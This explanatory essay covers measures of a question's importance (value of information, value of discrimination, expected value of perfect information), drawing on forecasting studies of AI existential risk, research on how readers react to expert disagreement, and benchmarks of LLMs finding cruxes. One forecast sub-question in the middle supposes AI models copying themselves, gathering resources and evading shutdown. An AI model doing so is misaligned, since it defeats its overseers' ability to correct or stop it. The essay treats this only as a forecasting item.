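The U.S. Supreme Court told judges to balance the probability of a merger against its magnitude but gave them no formula. Forecasting researchers have formulas for a related problem, measuring how much a question matters. One measures how much the answer should change a person's view of something else. Another measures how much closer to agreement the answer should bring two people who disagree. A third, from decision theory, measures how much knowing the answer could improve a person's choice. The three measures can rank the same questions quite differently.

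### How much would an answer teach?

Suppose someone cares about a yes-or-no main question, U, and could learn the answer to a sub-question, Q. Forecasters call Q a *crux* if its answer would change her view of U. The *value of information* (VOI) of Q is how much she should expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty about U.

Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy. If she gives U a probability of p, the entropy is H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent, and it falls to zero as she becomes certain either way. Let q be her probability that the answer to Q is yes, p<sub>1</sub> her probability for U if it is, and p<sub>0</sub> her probability for U if it is not. Then

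VOI = H(p) − qH(p<sub>1</sub>) − (1 − q)H(p<sub>0</sub>).

The first term is her uncertainty now. The other two give the uncertainty she expects to have left, averaged over the two answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied this measure to the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who puts the probability at 25 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer to a certain sub-question is yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2 per cent, and a no would raise it to 29.7 per cent.

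Her uncertainty now is 0.811 bits. It would be 0.335 bits after a yes and 0.878 bits after a no. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits, so the VOI is 0.811 − 0.769, or about 0.042 bits. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits, so the sub-question's VOI is about 5 per cent of the oracle's.

The most likely answer, a no, would raise her forecast from 25% to 29.7%, leaving her slightly less certain than she is now. The question is still informative because a yes would change her forecast much more, to 6.2%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). If she expected the answer to reassure her on balance, she should already be less worried.

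The percentage is more useful than the number of bits for comparing people who start from different places. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and would move to 3.37 per cent after a yes or 0.41 per cent after a no, again with a 20 per cent chance of a yes. The question is worth less than 0.008 bits to the sceptic, a fifth of the first person's figure. But the sceptic has only 0.081 bits of uncertainty in total, so the question is worth between 9 and 10 per cent of what an oracle would be.

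Because the formula weights each answer by its probability, a very unlikely answer adds little, even if it would greatly change someone's estimate. The median sceptic in the institute's study would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. Few other events would have moved the sceptics so far, but they gave this one only about a one-in-400 chance, so the question had almost no VOI for them. An AI system should mention those disasters to someone who asks what would change a sceptic's mind, but probably not to someone who asks what to investigate next.

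### Two camps on AI risk

The institute collected these forecasts in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events over a year or two. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists worried about the risk. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

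The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had told them. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. In an earlier tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, similarly found that four months of discussion hardly changed the forecasts of specialists or superforecasters, even though both groups had incentives to share their best arguments.

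Participants made forecasts on 37 sub-questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. For six of them, the table gives the VOI to the median member of each camp, as a percentage of the information an oracle would provide.

| Sub-question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43 | 0.00 |
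| Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| Will evaluators conclude that AI models can copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more? | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| Will top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90 per cent likely by 2100? | 0.00 | 0.45 |
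| Will the US economy grow by at least 4 per cent a year on average? | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The concerned camp trusted alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, much as the sceptics trusted superforecasters. For each camp, the most informative question was whether the people it trusted would change their minds, which makes sense because those people would presumably have learned something. But such a question is little help to a user who wants to understand the disagreement, because she still wouldn't know what they had learned.

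The percentages are small partly because few participants had the same most informative question. When Rosenberg and colleagues used each participant's own most informative question, its median value was 5.29 per cent of an oracle's for the concerned and 9.53 per cent for the sceptics. Even so, most of the disagreement between the two groups did not depend on anything they expected to learn by 2030.

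### When would two people move closer?

A question can teach both sides a lot without bringing them together. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much of their disagreement two people should expect to lose when they learn the answer. If D is their disagreement about U now, D<sub>1</sub> their disagreement after a yes, and D<sub>0</sub> their disagreement after a no, then

VOD = D − rD<sub>1</sub> − (1 − r)D<sub>0</sub>,

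where r is a compromise between their two probabilities for a yes. The institute calculates D on a logarithmic scale, by adding up how much each person's forecasting score would improve, on average, from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. A positive VOD means that they should expect to disagree less, and a negative one that they should expect to disagree more.

The best shared crux in the study was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues give figures for the pair of participants with the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap to about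 30 points. If they did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 per cent, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15 per cent and Yael put it at 31.5 per cent, which the institute combines into 22.2 per cent. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the pair's disagreement should then shrink by an expected 5.35 per cent, leaving a gap of about 21.5 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7. By either method, the question found after eight weeks of searching should reduce the median pair's disagreement by about one point out of 23.

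Yael should not expect even that narrowing. Yael thinks the wider gap has nearly a one-in-three chance, and with that weighting the two possible gaps average 22.7 points, the same as the current gap. The expected narrowing comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that a yes is less likely. In general, two people can't expect an answer to shrink the gap between them in percentage points if they agree about how likely each answer is and neither answer would reverse which of them is more worried.

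An ideal crux is a question on which two people disagree about the answer but agree about what it would mean for their larger disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent, and Bob, who puts it at 40. Both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI sets off an explosion of economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 per cent likely if it doesn't. Alice gives the explosion a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44. Nearly all of their disagreement is about economic growth, and it will disappear once they know whether the explosion happened. The real participants often disagreed about what the evidence would mean, so they would go on disagreeing after seeing it.

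The question about the alignment researchers had the highest VOI for the concerned camp of any question due to resolve by 2030, but the lowest VOD of all. The median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 6 per cent if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 32 per cent if they didn't, while the sceptics would stay at 0.1 per cent either way. Both camps thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the gap would probably widen. An AI system that used VOI to choose which sub-questions to mention would include this one, but a mediator trying to bring the camps together would leave it out.

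### Finding better questions

Perhaps the participants had failed to think of good cruxes. In a second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether structured interviews could produce better ones. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event that might happen by about 2030 and would change that probability a lot, before moving on to later events. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram of events in which each branch ends with its own probability of extinction.

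The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters rated them, spending about a minute on each. The superforecasters then spent longer on a smaller set and on some of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

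The ninefold difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the average interview question for 2030 was worth only 1.2 per cent of an oracle. The forecasting sites were also a fairly weak comparison, since people there choose questions that interest them, such as whether an AI can beat a chess champion, and were not looking for indicators of extinction. Still, the study shows that a popular question can be nearly worthless as a guide to a bigger one. An AI system that judged a dispute's importance by how much people talk about it would make the same mistake as the sites.

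With only eight raters, one person can decide the ranking. The top-ranked question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It averaged 3.55 per cent of the value of an oracle, but most of that came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a one in 200 chance and would have raised their forecast of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened. The other raters thought the event much more likely and would hardly have changed their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two individual questions, so the study is better evidence for the method than for the ranking.

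### Changing beliefs and changing decisions

VOI and VOD both measure changes in belief, and neither formula includes a person's possible actions. To measure practical importance, we also need to know what her options are and what each would be worth.

Suppose a council has to protect a town from flooding. A sea wall would be worth £6 million to the town whatever happens. A restored marsh would be worth £10 million if one camp of engineers is right about how marshes absorb storms, and £2 million if the other camp is. The council thinks the camps are equally likely to be right, so if it chooses now, it can expect an average of £6 million from either option. If it first learned who was right, it would restore the marsh if the first camp was right and build the wall if the second was. That would raise the average to £8 million, so settling the disagreement before choosing is worth £2 million.

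Decision theorists call this the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). It is the average payoff of choosing the best option after learning the truth, minus the payoff of the option that looks best beforehand. The council should pay no more than this for research.

Now suppose the marsh would be worth £10 million if the first camp is right and £7 million if the second is. The marsh is worth more than the wall either way, so learning who is right is worth nothing. The engineers disagree as much as before, and the council's uncertainty is still one bit of entropy, so a measure of belief alone would give the same result in both situations. GRADE panels use the same reasoning when they ask whether conflicting estimates fall on different sides of a threshold.

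The two kinds of measure can also differ in the other direction, because weak evidence can be worth a lot when a decision is finely balanced. In the first version, suppose a small study would move the council from even odds that the first camp is right to either 60 or 40 per cent. That removes only about 3 per cent of its uncertainty. But at 60 per cent the marsh is worth £6.8 million and the council should build it, while at 40 per cent it should build the wall. The average rises from £6 million to £6.4 million, so the study provides a fifth of the value of perfect information.

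The AI forecasts can be read in the same way. The median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32 per cent. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance should lead to the same policy, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". If so, the disagreement makes no practical difference to a government deciding whether to act at all. It could still matter to a government deciding whether to halt AI development, which might be justified at 25 per cent but not at 1 per cent.

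Calculating the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) requires payoffs that everyone concerned can accept. Engineers can estimate what a flood would cost, but people who disagree about ethics may not agree on which outcome counts as the loss.

### Where the measures run out

Each of these formulas needs a main question precise enough to have a probability, and the choice of question can change how large the disagreement looks. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics ended at 0.12 per cent and the concerned camp at 20 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, and there the medians were 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned camp. The camps disagreed largely about when the harm would come and whether it would go as far as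 extinction. A user who asks whether experts disagree about "AI risk" could mean either question.

The formulas also require conditional probabilities, which people find hard to give. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters' first answers often broke the rules of probability by implying that extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction overall. The survey software had to prompt them to revise.

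A coherent answer can still be ambiguous. If governments pass strict AI laws, the laws might reduce the risk, but they might also be a sign that something alarming has happened. Most participants in the 2023 study seem to have counted both effects, so their forecasts don't show whether they think such laws would help. One question in the later study asked whether the world would still lack a highly capable, well-aligned AI system by 2070. On average, a yes made the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned system as a sign that nobody had built a highly capable one.

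That question had 14.7 per cent of the value of an oracle for the experts, who ranked it first of 13, and 0.4 per cent for the superforecasters. With samples this small, some of the difference may be noise. But people with different views of how the world works should find different evidence informative, so VOI depends on both the question and the person. An AI system could report a value for each group. To report a single value, it would have to decide whose probabilities to use, and track records don't yet settle that. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's follow-up to its earlier tournament, found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

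The values of several questions also cannot always be added up to get their combined value. Suppose a safe opens only if exactly one of two switches is on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. After learning the position of one switch, you would still put the chance of the safe opening at 50%, so you have to learn both to know whether it will open. A ranking of single questions would therefore put both switches at the bottom. The 2023 study did not collect forecasts that depended on several answers at once, so it could not have detected cruxes of this kind.

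*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay, says the institute does better than other forecasting projects, but that its cruxes still don't help a reader improve her own model of the world. The complaint is partly fair, because participants spent only about ten minutes on each of 33 of the 37 sub-questions and gave brief reasons. A reader who learns that a question is worth 2 per cent of an oracle can't tell whether she should find it equally informative unless someone explains the connection.

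Structural importance is even harder to measure. VOI depends on how likely each answer is, so a settled question scores close to zero even if many other conclusions depend on it. Climate scientists are already nearly certain that people are warming the planet, so confirming it would teach them almost nothing. By this measure, the cause of global warming would rank below the dispute over Arctic winters, even though much more of climate science would have to change if the accepted answer about the cause were wrong.

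There is no agreed measure of a disagreement's structural importance, meaning how many of a field's other claims would change if the answer did. Counting them would not require probabilities, but somebody would have to list the field's claims, and the count would depend on whether the list treated the theory of evolution as one claim or a thousand. Somebody would also have to decide how much each claim matters and which ones scientists would give up, since they can often save a theory by revising something else, as Lakatos's astronomer showed. No field has an agreed way of making these choices.

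Choosing questions because they can be measured may even favour peripheral ones. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness. Researchers in such projects look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction. The paper warns that they can end up compromising on a test of a peripheral prediction, which has little to do with the theories' main claims. Such a test might give a clear result without helping to settle the main dispute.

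## How do readers respond when told that experts disagree?

An accurate statement about how much a disagreement matters is useful only if readers understand it. It could also backfire, because a writer who calls a dispute minor has to mention it, and readers may remember only that experts disagree. Psychologists have studied how people react to expert disagreement and how well they understand graded labels.

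### Conflict and other kinds of doubt

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants. In each, some people read a scientific claim with an expression of uncertainty and others read it without one. Gustafson and Rice sorted the uncertainty into four kinds. *Deficient* uncertainty is a known gap, as when an article mentions that more research is needed. *Technical* uncertainty is a range or a probability, such as "7–15 cm" or "a 65% chance". *Scientific* uncertainty is the general possibility that later discoveries will change what scientists think. *Consensus* uncertainty is disagreement among experts or conflict in the evidence.

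Gustafson and Rice found that most of the harm came from disagreement among experts. Of the 29 publications that tested it, 17 found negative effects, such as weaker belief in the claim, less trust in its source or less willingness to follow advice. Koehler's experiment with economists' comments is one of the 17. In another, reports of conflicting views on mammography made people's attitudes less favourable and their emotional reactions more negative. Technical uncertainty generally had positive effects or none.

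The negative effects that Gustafson and Rice record aren't always bad. In five of the 17 publications, the only one was that readers thought scientists were less certain. That conclusion is wrong if the question is whether vaccines cause autism, but right when experts really are divided. We can't tell from the review how often readers drew the right conclusion, because it excludes experiments that measured comprehension.

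Gustafson and Rice suggest that disagreement may do more damage than an error range because people dislike conflict more than vagueness. A reader who hears about a disagreement also learns that someone qualified thinks the claim is wrong, which she would not learn from an error range.

In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) compared conflicting estimates with vague ones while keeping the numbers the same. In their first experiment, 100 people imagined making several choices, such as whether to buy a new medicine. Some heard from two bloggers who each said that it helped between 30 and 70 per cent of patients. Others heard from one blogger who said 30 per cent and another who said 70. The people given conflicting estimates found the bloggers less credible and preferred the uncertain options less strongly. In a later experiment, the effect on preferences shrank when the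 researchers offset the loss of credibility. People seem to react to conflict partly by doubting the sources, so it might help to explain how two competent people could disagree.

Readers seem to trust experts more when the experts agree that a matter is uncertain than when they disagree about it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, cites research in which readers trusted experts less when half said aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all of them said the link was uncertain.

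More recent work suggests that disagreement is less harmful. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled the results of 43 articles and found that disagreement made attitudes less favourable by only 0.12 standard deviations and had no clear effect on credibility. Technical uncertainty harmed attitudes slightly more, by 0.15 standard deviations, but that estimate is based on only three results. In *Navigating doubt* (2026), 946 Dutch participants imagined having a severe headache and read about a new medicine. They were less willing to take it if the message said that its effectiveness was uncertain, but it made no difference whether the stated reason was expert disagreement, limited evidence or that the drug worked only under certain conditions.

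In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found no overall effect on trust across 28 studies of uncertainty in general, 23 of which had null results. Most of the studies used invented communicators, so they are weak evidence about sources readers already know, such as a chatbot they use every day. Still, an AI system that mentions a real dispute probably won't reduce trust in scientists much. It may well make readers less sure of the disputed claim, as it should.

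### Ninety-seven per cent, and a crisis

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) concluded from survey experiments that even modest dissent among experts reduced public support for environmental policy. The experiments varied the share of experts who appeared to agree, using figures such as 60, 80 and 98 per cent. According to Gustafson and Rice, greater agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists. It lowered support among people who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion.

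Researchers have tested the opposite approach, emphasising agreement, most extensively on climate change. Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, divided 10,527 people into three groups of about 3,500. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read the same statement, and also that 88 per cent agree that climate change is a crisis. The third read a control message. Before reading the messages, participants estimated the first figure at about 85 per cent on average.

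The 97 per cent message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations compared with the control message. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of the people who read it would be above the control group's average. The message changed people's own beliefs much less. It raised belief that humans are the main cause by 0.10 standard deviations, which by the same calculation puts 54 per cent above the control average, and worry by 0.05. It had no clear effect on support for public action.

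The sentence about a crisis is the closest thing in these experiments to a statement of importance. Compared with the 97 per cent message alone, it barely changed worry, support for action or belief in a crisis (by 0.02 standard deviations or less), but it made people more confident in their estimates of how much scientists agreed.

This finding is weak evidence against telling people how much a disagreement matters. On average, participants had already guessed that 84 per cent of scientists considered climate change a crisis, so they learned little from the true figure. The sentence also concerned the stakes of climate change as a whole and did not explain what depends on any particular dispute. People who have never heard of climate sensitivity are much less likely to know what depends on a dispute about it.

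People who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than other people, mainly because they started further from the truth. This finding and the result that greater agreement lowered policy support among distrustful people can both be true, because a distrustful reader can learn that scientists agree without liking the policy any better.

### Do readers understand graded words?

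An AI system could give each dispute an *importance grade*, such as peripheral, significant or core. Readers would need to know the order of the grades and roughly how far apart they are.

The IPCC already uses a scale of words for probability. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how laypeople understood such words, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. People took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each word, people's interpretations were closer to the IPCC's, and people distinguished better between the words.

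In recommendations to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) proposed pairing words such as "likely" with numerical ranges and letting authors narrow a range when their data justified it. If "likely" normally meant 60 to 85 per cent, an author with better evidence could write "likely (65%–75%)".

Expressing uncertainty in numbers may also preserve trust better than expressing it in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* combines four studies in which people read statistics with or without a statement of uncertainty. A verbal statement raised perceived uncertainty by 0.88 standard deviations, and a numerical range raised it by 0.43. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people. Adding a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not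 in its source. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, saying only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

The scientific journal eLife has come closer than the IPCC to printing importance grades. In 2022 it announced that the short assessments accompanying its articles would use one fixed set of words for a finding's significance and another for the strength of its evidence. The lowest grade of significance is "useful". A finding is "valuable" if it has implications for one subfield and "important" if its implications extend further, so these two grades resemble structural importance. Above them are "fundamental" findings, which substantially advance understanding of major questions, and "landmark" findings, which should have widespread influence.

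The words for rating evidence are, from strongest to weakest, "exceptional", "compelling", "convincing", "solid", "incomplete" and "inadequate". Readers of an assessment see only the words the editors and reviewers chose, not the whole scale.

Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, suspected that readers would not know the order of eLife's terms. They wrote a plainer vocabulary, running from "very high importance" to "very low importance" and from "very strong support" to "very weak support". They then showed 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, one-line descriptions of imaginary studies. Participants rated each study's importance or strength of support from 0 to 100, and did multiplication problems between ratings. The table gives the median ratings for importance.

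| eLife's word | Median | Plainer phrase | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 94 | Very high importance | 90 |
| Fundamental | 83 | High importance | 80 |
| Important | 72 | Moderate importance | 50 |
| Valuable | 70 | Low importance | 15 |
| Useful | 60 | Very low importance | 8 |

Only 20 per cent of participants gave ratings that put eLife's five words for significance in the intended order, and 15 per cent did so for its six words for strength of evidence. With plainer phrases, 62 per cent got the order right for significance and 67 per cent for strength of evidence.

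Someone who ordered the five words at random would get them all right once in 120 attempts on average, so eLife's words did convey something, and most people who got the order wrong reversed only one or two pairs. But the median ratings of "important" and "valuable" were only two points apart. A reader who treats them as synonyms misses the distinction between a finding that matters to one subfield and one that matters beyond it.

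Even with the plainer phrases, more than a third of these highly educated people made a mistake, often by confusing adjacent grades such as "low" and "very low". Hardwicke and colleagues suspect this happened because participants judged each phrase without seeing the rest. They suggest printing the whole scale beside each assessment and highlighting the chosen grade, since people seldom look up an explanation published elsewhere. They did not test this suggestion, or whether eLife's editors and reviewers judge importance correctly.

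The scale of peripheral, significant and core would have some of the same problems. "Significant" also has a statistical meaning, which is why Hardwicke and colleagues replaced eLife's "significance" with "importance". But "peripheral" makes clear that a dispute is minor, whereas eLife's lowest grade still sounds like praise.

The IPCC's remedy is harder to copy because there is no agreed measure of structural importance to print beside a grade such as "core". A sentence about consequences might serve the same purpose, such as "Whichever side is right about Arctic winters, people are still causing global warming." An experiment would have to test whether readers understand that sentence better than a grade.

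### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described above told readers how much the dispute mattered, and Gustafson and Rice's summary of 48 publications doesn't indicate that any of those studies did either. The closest are two studies of climate change that warned people about misleading tactics, a technique called *inoculation*. Reports of disagreement made people think scientists were less certain, but inoculation could eliminate this effect, so a little context can prevent a false impression. However, those warnings were about misinformation, and an importance grade would also have to work for honest disputes.

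To test that, researchers could ask people to read a chatbot's answer about either climate sensitivity, a core dispute, or the effect of Arctic warming on winters further south, a more peripheral one. All answers about the same dispute would describe the positions, the division of experts and the evidence in the same words. One group would read only this answer. A second would also see the dispute graded as core or peripheral. In place of the grade, a third would read a sentence explaining what would and would not change if each side were right. A fourth would read an extra sentence of the same length about the history of the research, to check whether any additional text reassures people.

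The study would need both central and peripheral disputes. If researchers tested only peripheral ones, a label that merely calmed readers would look like a success. A fifth group should see the wrong grade and be told afterwards that it was wrong. If they accepted that grade as readily as other participants accepted the right one, a system's mistakes about importance would mislead its users, however clear the labels were.

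The main outcome should be comprehension. Participants would see a list of claims and mark the ones that scientists would have to revise if a particular side won. In a dispute over climate sensitivity, for instance, they should mark a claim about the size of the remaining carbon budget, which depends on sensitivity, but not the claim that people are causing global warming. A participant's score could be the share of dependent claims she marked minus the share of independent claims she marked. Someone who marked four of five dependent claims and one of five independent claims would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Marking everything or nothing would score zero.

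Researchers should also ask readers how strong they think the evidence is and how they think the experts are divided. This would help show whether readers confuse the importance of a disagreement with the certainty of the evidence or with how many experts support each side. Researchers should measure trust in the scientists separately from trust in the chatbot, and repeat the questions a few weeks later.

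A study would need about 70 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, like the effect of the 97 per cent message on perceived agreement. It would need nearly 1,600 in each to detect a difference of 0.10, which is more typical of effects on attitudes.

If people who saw the correct grade scored no better than people who saw only the description, that would count against labelling. If the explanatory sentence raised scores but the grade did not, the system should explain the consequences and leave out the grade.

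Some results would show that labels do harm. Readers told that the Arctic dispute is peripheral might conclude that scientists have settled it, which would leave them worse informed than if they had seen no label. A reader who runs a power grid might then ignore research that she needs. Readers told that climate sensitivity is a core question might start to doubt that people are causing global warming, even though neither side disputes that people are.

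In one experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, reports of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety made people who already supported vaccines more supportive and people who opposed them less supportive. An importance grade might also divide readers this way without changing their average trust, so the researchers would have to ask about participants' views beforehand and report the results for each side.

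## Can AI models tell which sub-questions matter?

A chatbot asked whether an airline will go bankrupt may reply that the key question is whether the airline has enough cash. The user could take this to mean that people who study airlines regard cash as central, that learning how much cash the airline has would change a sensible person's forecast, or that the chatbot's own forecast depended on the airline's cash. A model could be right about one of these and wrong about the others, so they need separate tests.

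### Which answers would move a market?

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find sub-questions whose answers change people's forecasts. The 293 main questions came from Polymarket, a betting website where the price of a bet serves as a rough probability of the event. For each question, the researchers chose a period of up to 30 days and gave every model the same news articles, all published before the period began. Each model then wrote one yes-or-no sub-question that events should settle within the period.

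A second AI system searched the news to find out whether the answer was yes or no, and when it became known. People who checked a sample agreed with it in 92.6 per cent of cases. The researchers then compared the average price of the main bet in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after. If the price moves from p to p′, the sub-question scores

p′ log<sub>2</sub>(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) bits.

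The score is zero if the price stays put, and it grows with the size of the move in either direction. A sub-question's value of information averages over both possible answers, whereas the score reflects only the answer that happened. But if the market's prices are right on average, the average score over many sub-questions estimates their average value of information. The researchers could have used the fall in entropy, which has the same long-run average, but it is negative when news makes the election more uncertain. A scandal that takes a candidate's chances from 90 to 50 per cent would score −0.531 bits by that measure, compared with 0.737 by the formula above.

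Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models, with an average of 0.016 bits. A sub-question answered at a random hour would have scored 0.007, and one answered at the moment of the largest price movement, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.129. The price moved by an average of 2.7 percentage points around the answers to Claude's questions, compared with 1.9 points around a random hour and 13.1 points around the hour of the largest movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, but the other five models did not.

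The models' scores correlated at 0.90 with an index of general capability that combines more than 50 benchmarks, which suggests that newer models would do better. Dai and colleagues could not test the newest ones, because a model trained after the events might have had the outcomes in its training data. The correlation is also based on only eight models, and the margins of error on their scores overlap heavily.

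Small differences in wording could change a score greatly. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one main question asked whether any of them would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by mid-November, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether the authorities would both arrest and charge one. When police arrested two suspects on 25 October, the market price rose from about 24 to 43 per cent, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after the market had reacted, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits. A reader would have learned much the same from either question about what the return of the jewels depended on.

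A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, generated a sub-question about whether the authorities would recover any of the jewels by mid-November. A yes would almost have settled the main question, but no jewels turned up, the price hardly moved at the deadline, and the sub-question scored 0.0002. The answer was no for about 64 per cent of all the sub-questions, in many cases because the event did not occur in time. People can learn a lot from weeks in which nothing happens, but they learn it gradually, so comparing one day with the next will miss most of it. Readers can therefore learn little about a single sub-question from its score, and Dai and colleagues rely only on the averages.

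They also tested whether the sub-questions improved forecasts by having three other models predict the main outcomes, first without help and then with a sub-question and its eventual answer. With Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions, the three models' average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's sub-questions helped much less, apparently because many were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence.

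Taken alone, the answers to the sub-questions predicted the main event poorly. Across all eight models, 32.4 per cent of the sub-questions had the answer yes when the main event occurred, compared with 29.5 per cent when it didn't. For the best three models, the difference was 11 or 12 percentage points. This comparison probably understates how well the answers predicted the main event, because some sub-questions presumably asked about events that made it less likely, and those would cancel out some of the others.

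*CruxBench* shows that the best models it tested had a slight ability to predict what would change informed opinion within a few weeks. News reports could settle all of its questions. No market sets a price on whether one dispute in climate science or ethics depends on another, so this method can't test whether models can identify such dependencies.

Models may be better at finding the crux of an argument they have in front of them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models that disagreed about expert-level exam questions looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. A weaker model then judged the answers and was right 62.1 per cent of the time, against 49.2 per cent after a conventional debate in which neither side could concede. Some of that gain may have come from the models reaching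 agreement, which makes judging easy, rather than from the cruxes they found.

### Which questions moved the model?

A model that forecasts the same event several times will reason somewhat differently each time. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) used this variation in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* to find out what the forecasts depended on. They count a sub-question as a crux if a model's forecasts take different sides on it and its answer could have changed the conclusion. In one of their examples, whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the importance of a rival airline's bankruptcy was a crux if the forecasts differed over it, while Frontier's cash was not if every forecast assumed the same thing about it.

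This is narrower than importance. If every forecast relied on the same assumption, reversing it might overturn them all, but comparing the forecasts could not reveal how much the assumption matters.

The researchers compared three ways of finding cruxes: asking a model to name them in advance, extracting the premises behind one finished forecast, and comparing many forecasts in pairs to extract the points on which they disagreed. The last method requires the most resources, and they used it as the standard for judging the other two.

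Most of the researchers' data came from 59 games in the 2026 American college basketball tournament. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, forecast each game nine times from scouting reports prepared beforehand. The same model read all the reports and predicted the cruxes. They also used 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, including elections and the Frontier question. For each event, GPT-5 nano made about 30 forecasts using web searches, and the larger GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes from the question alone.

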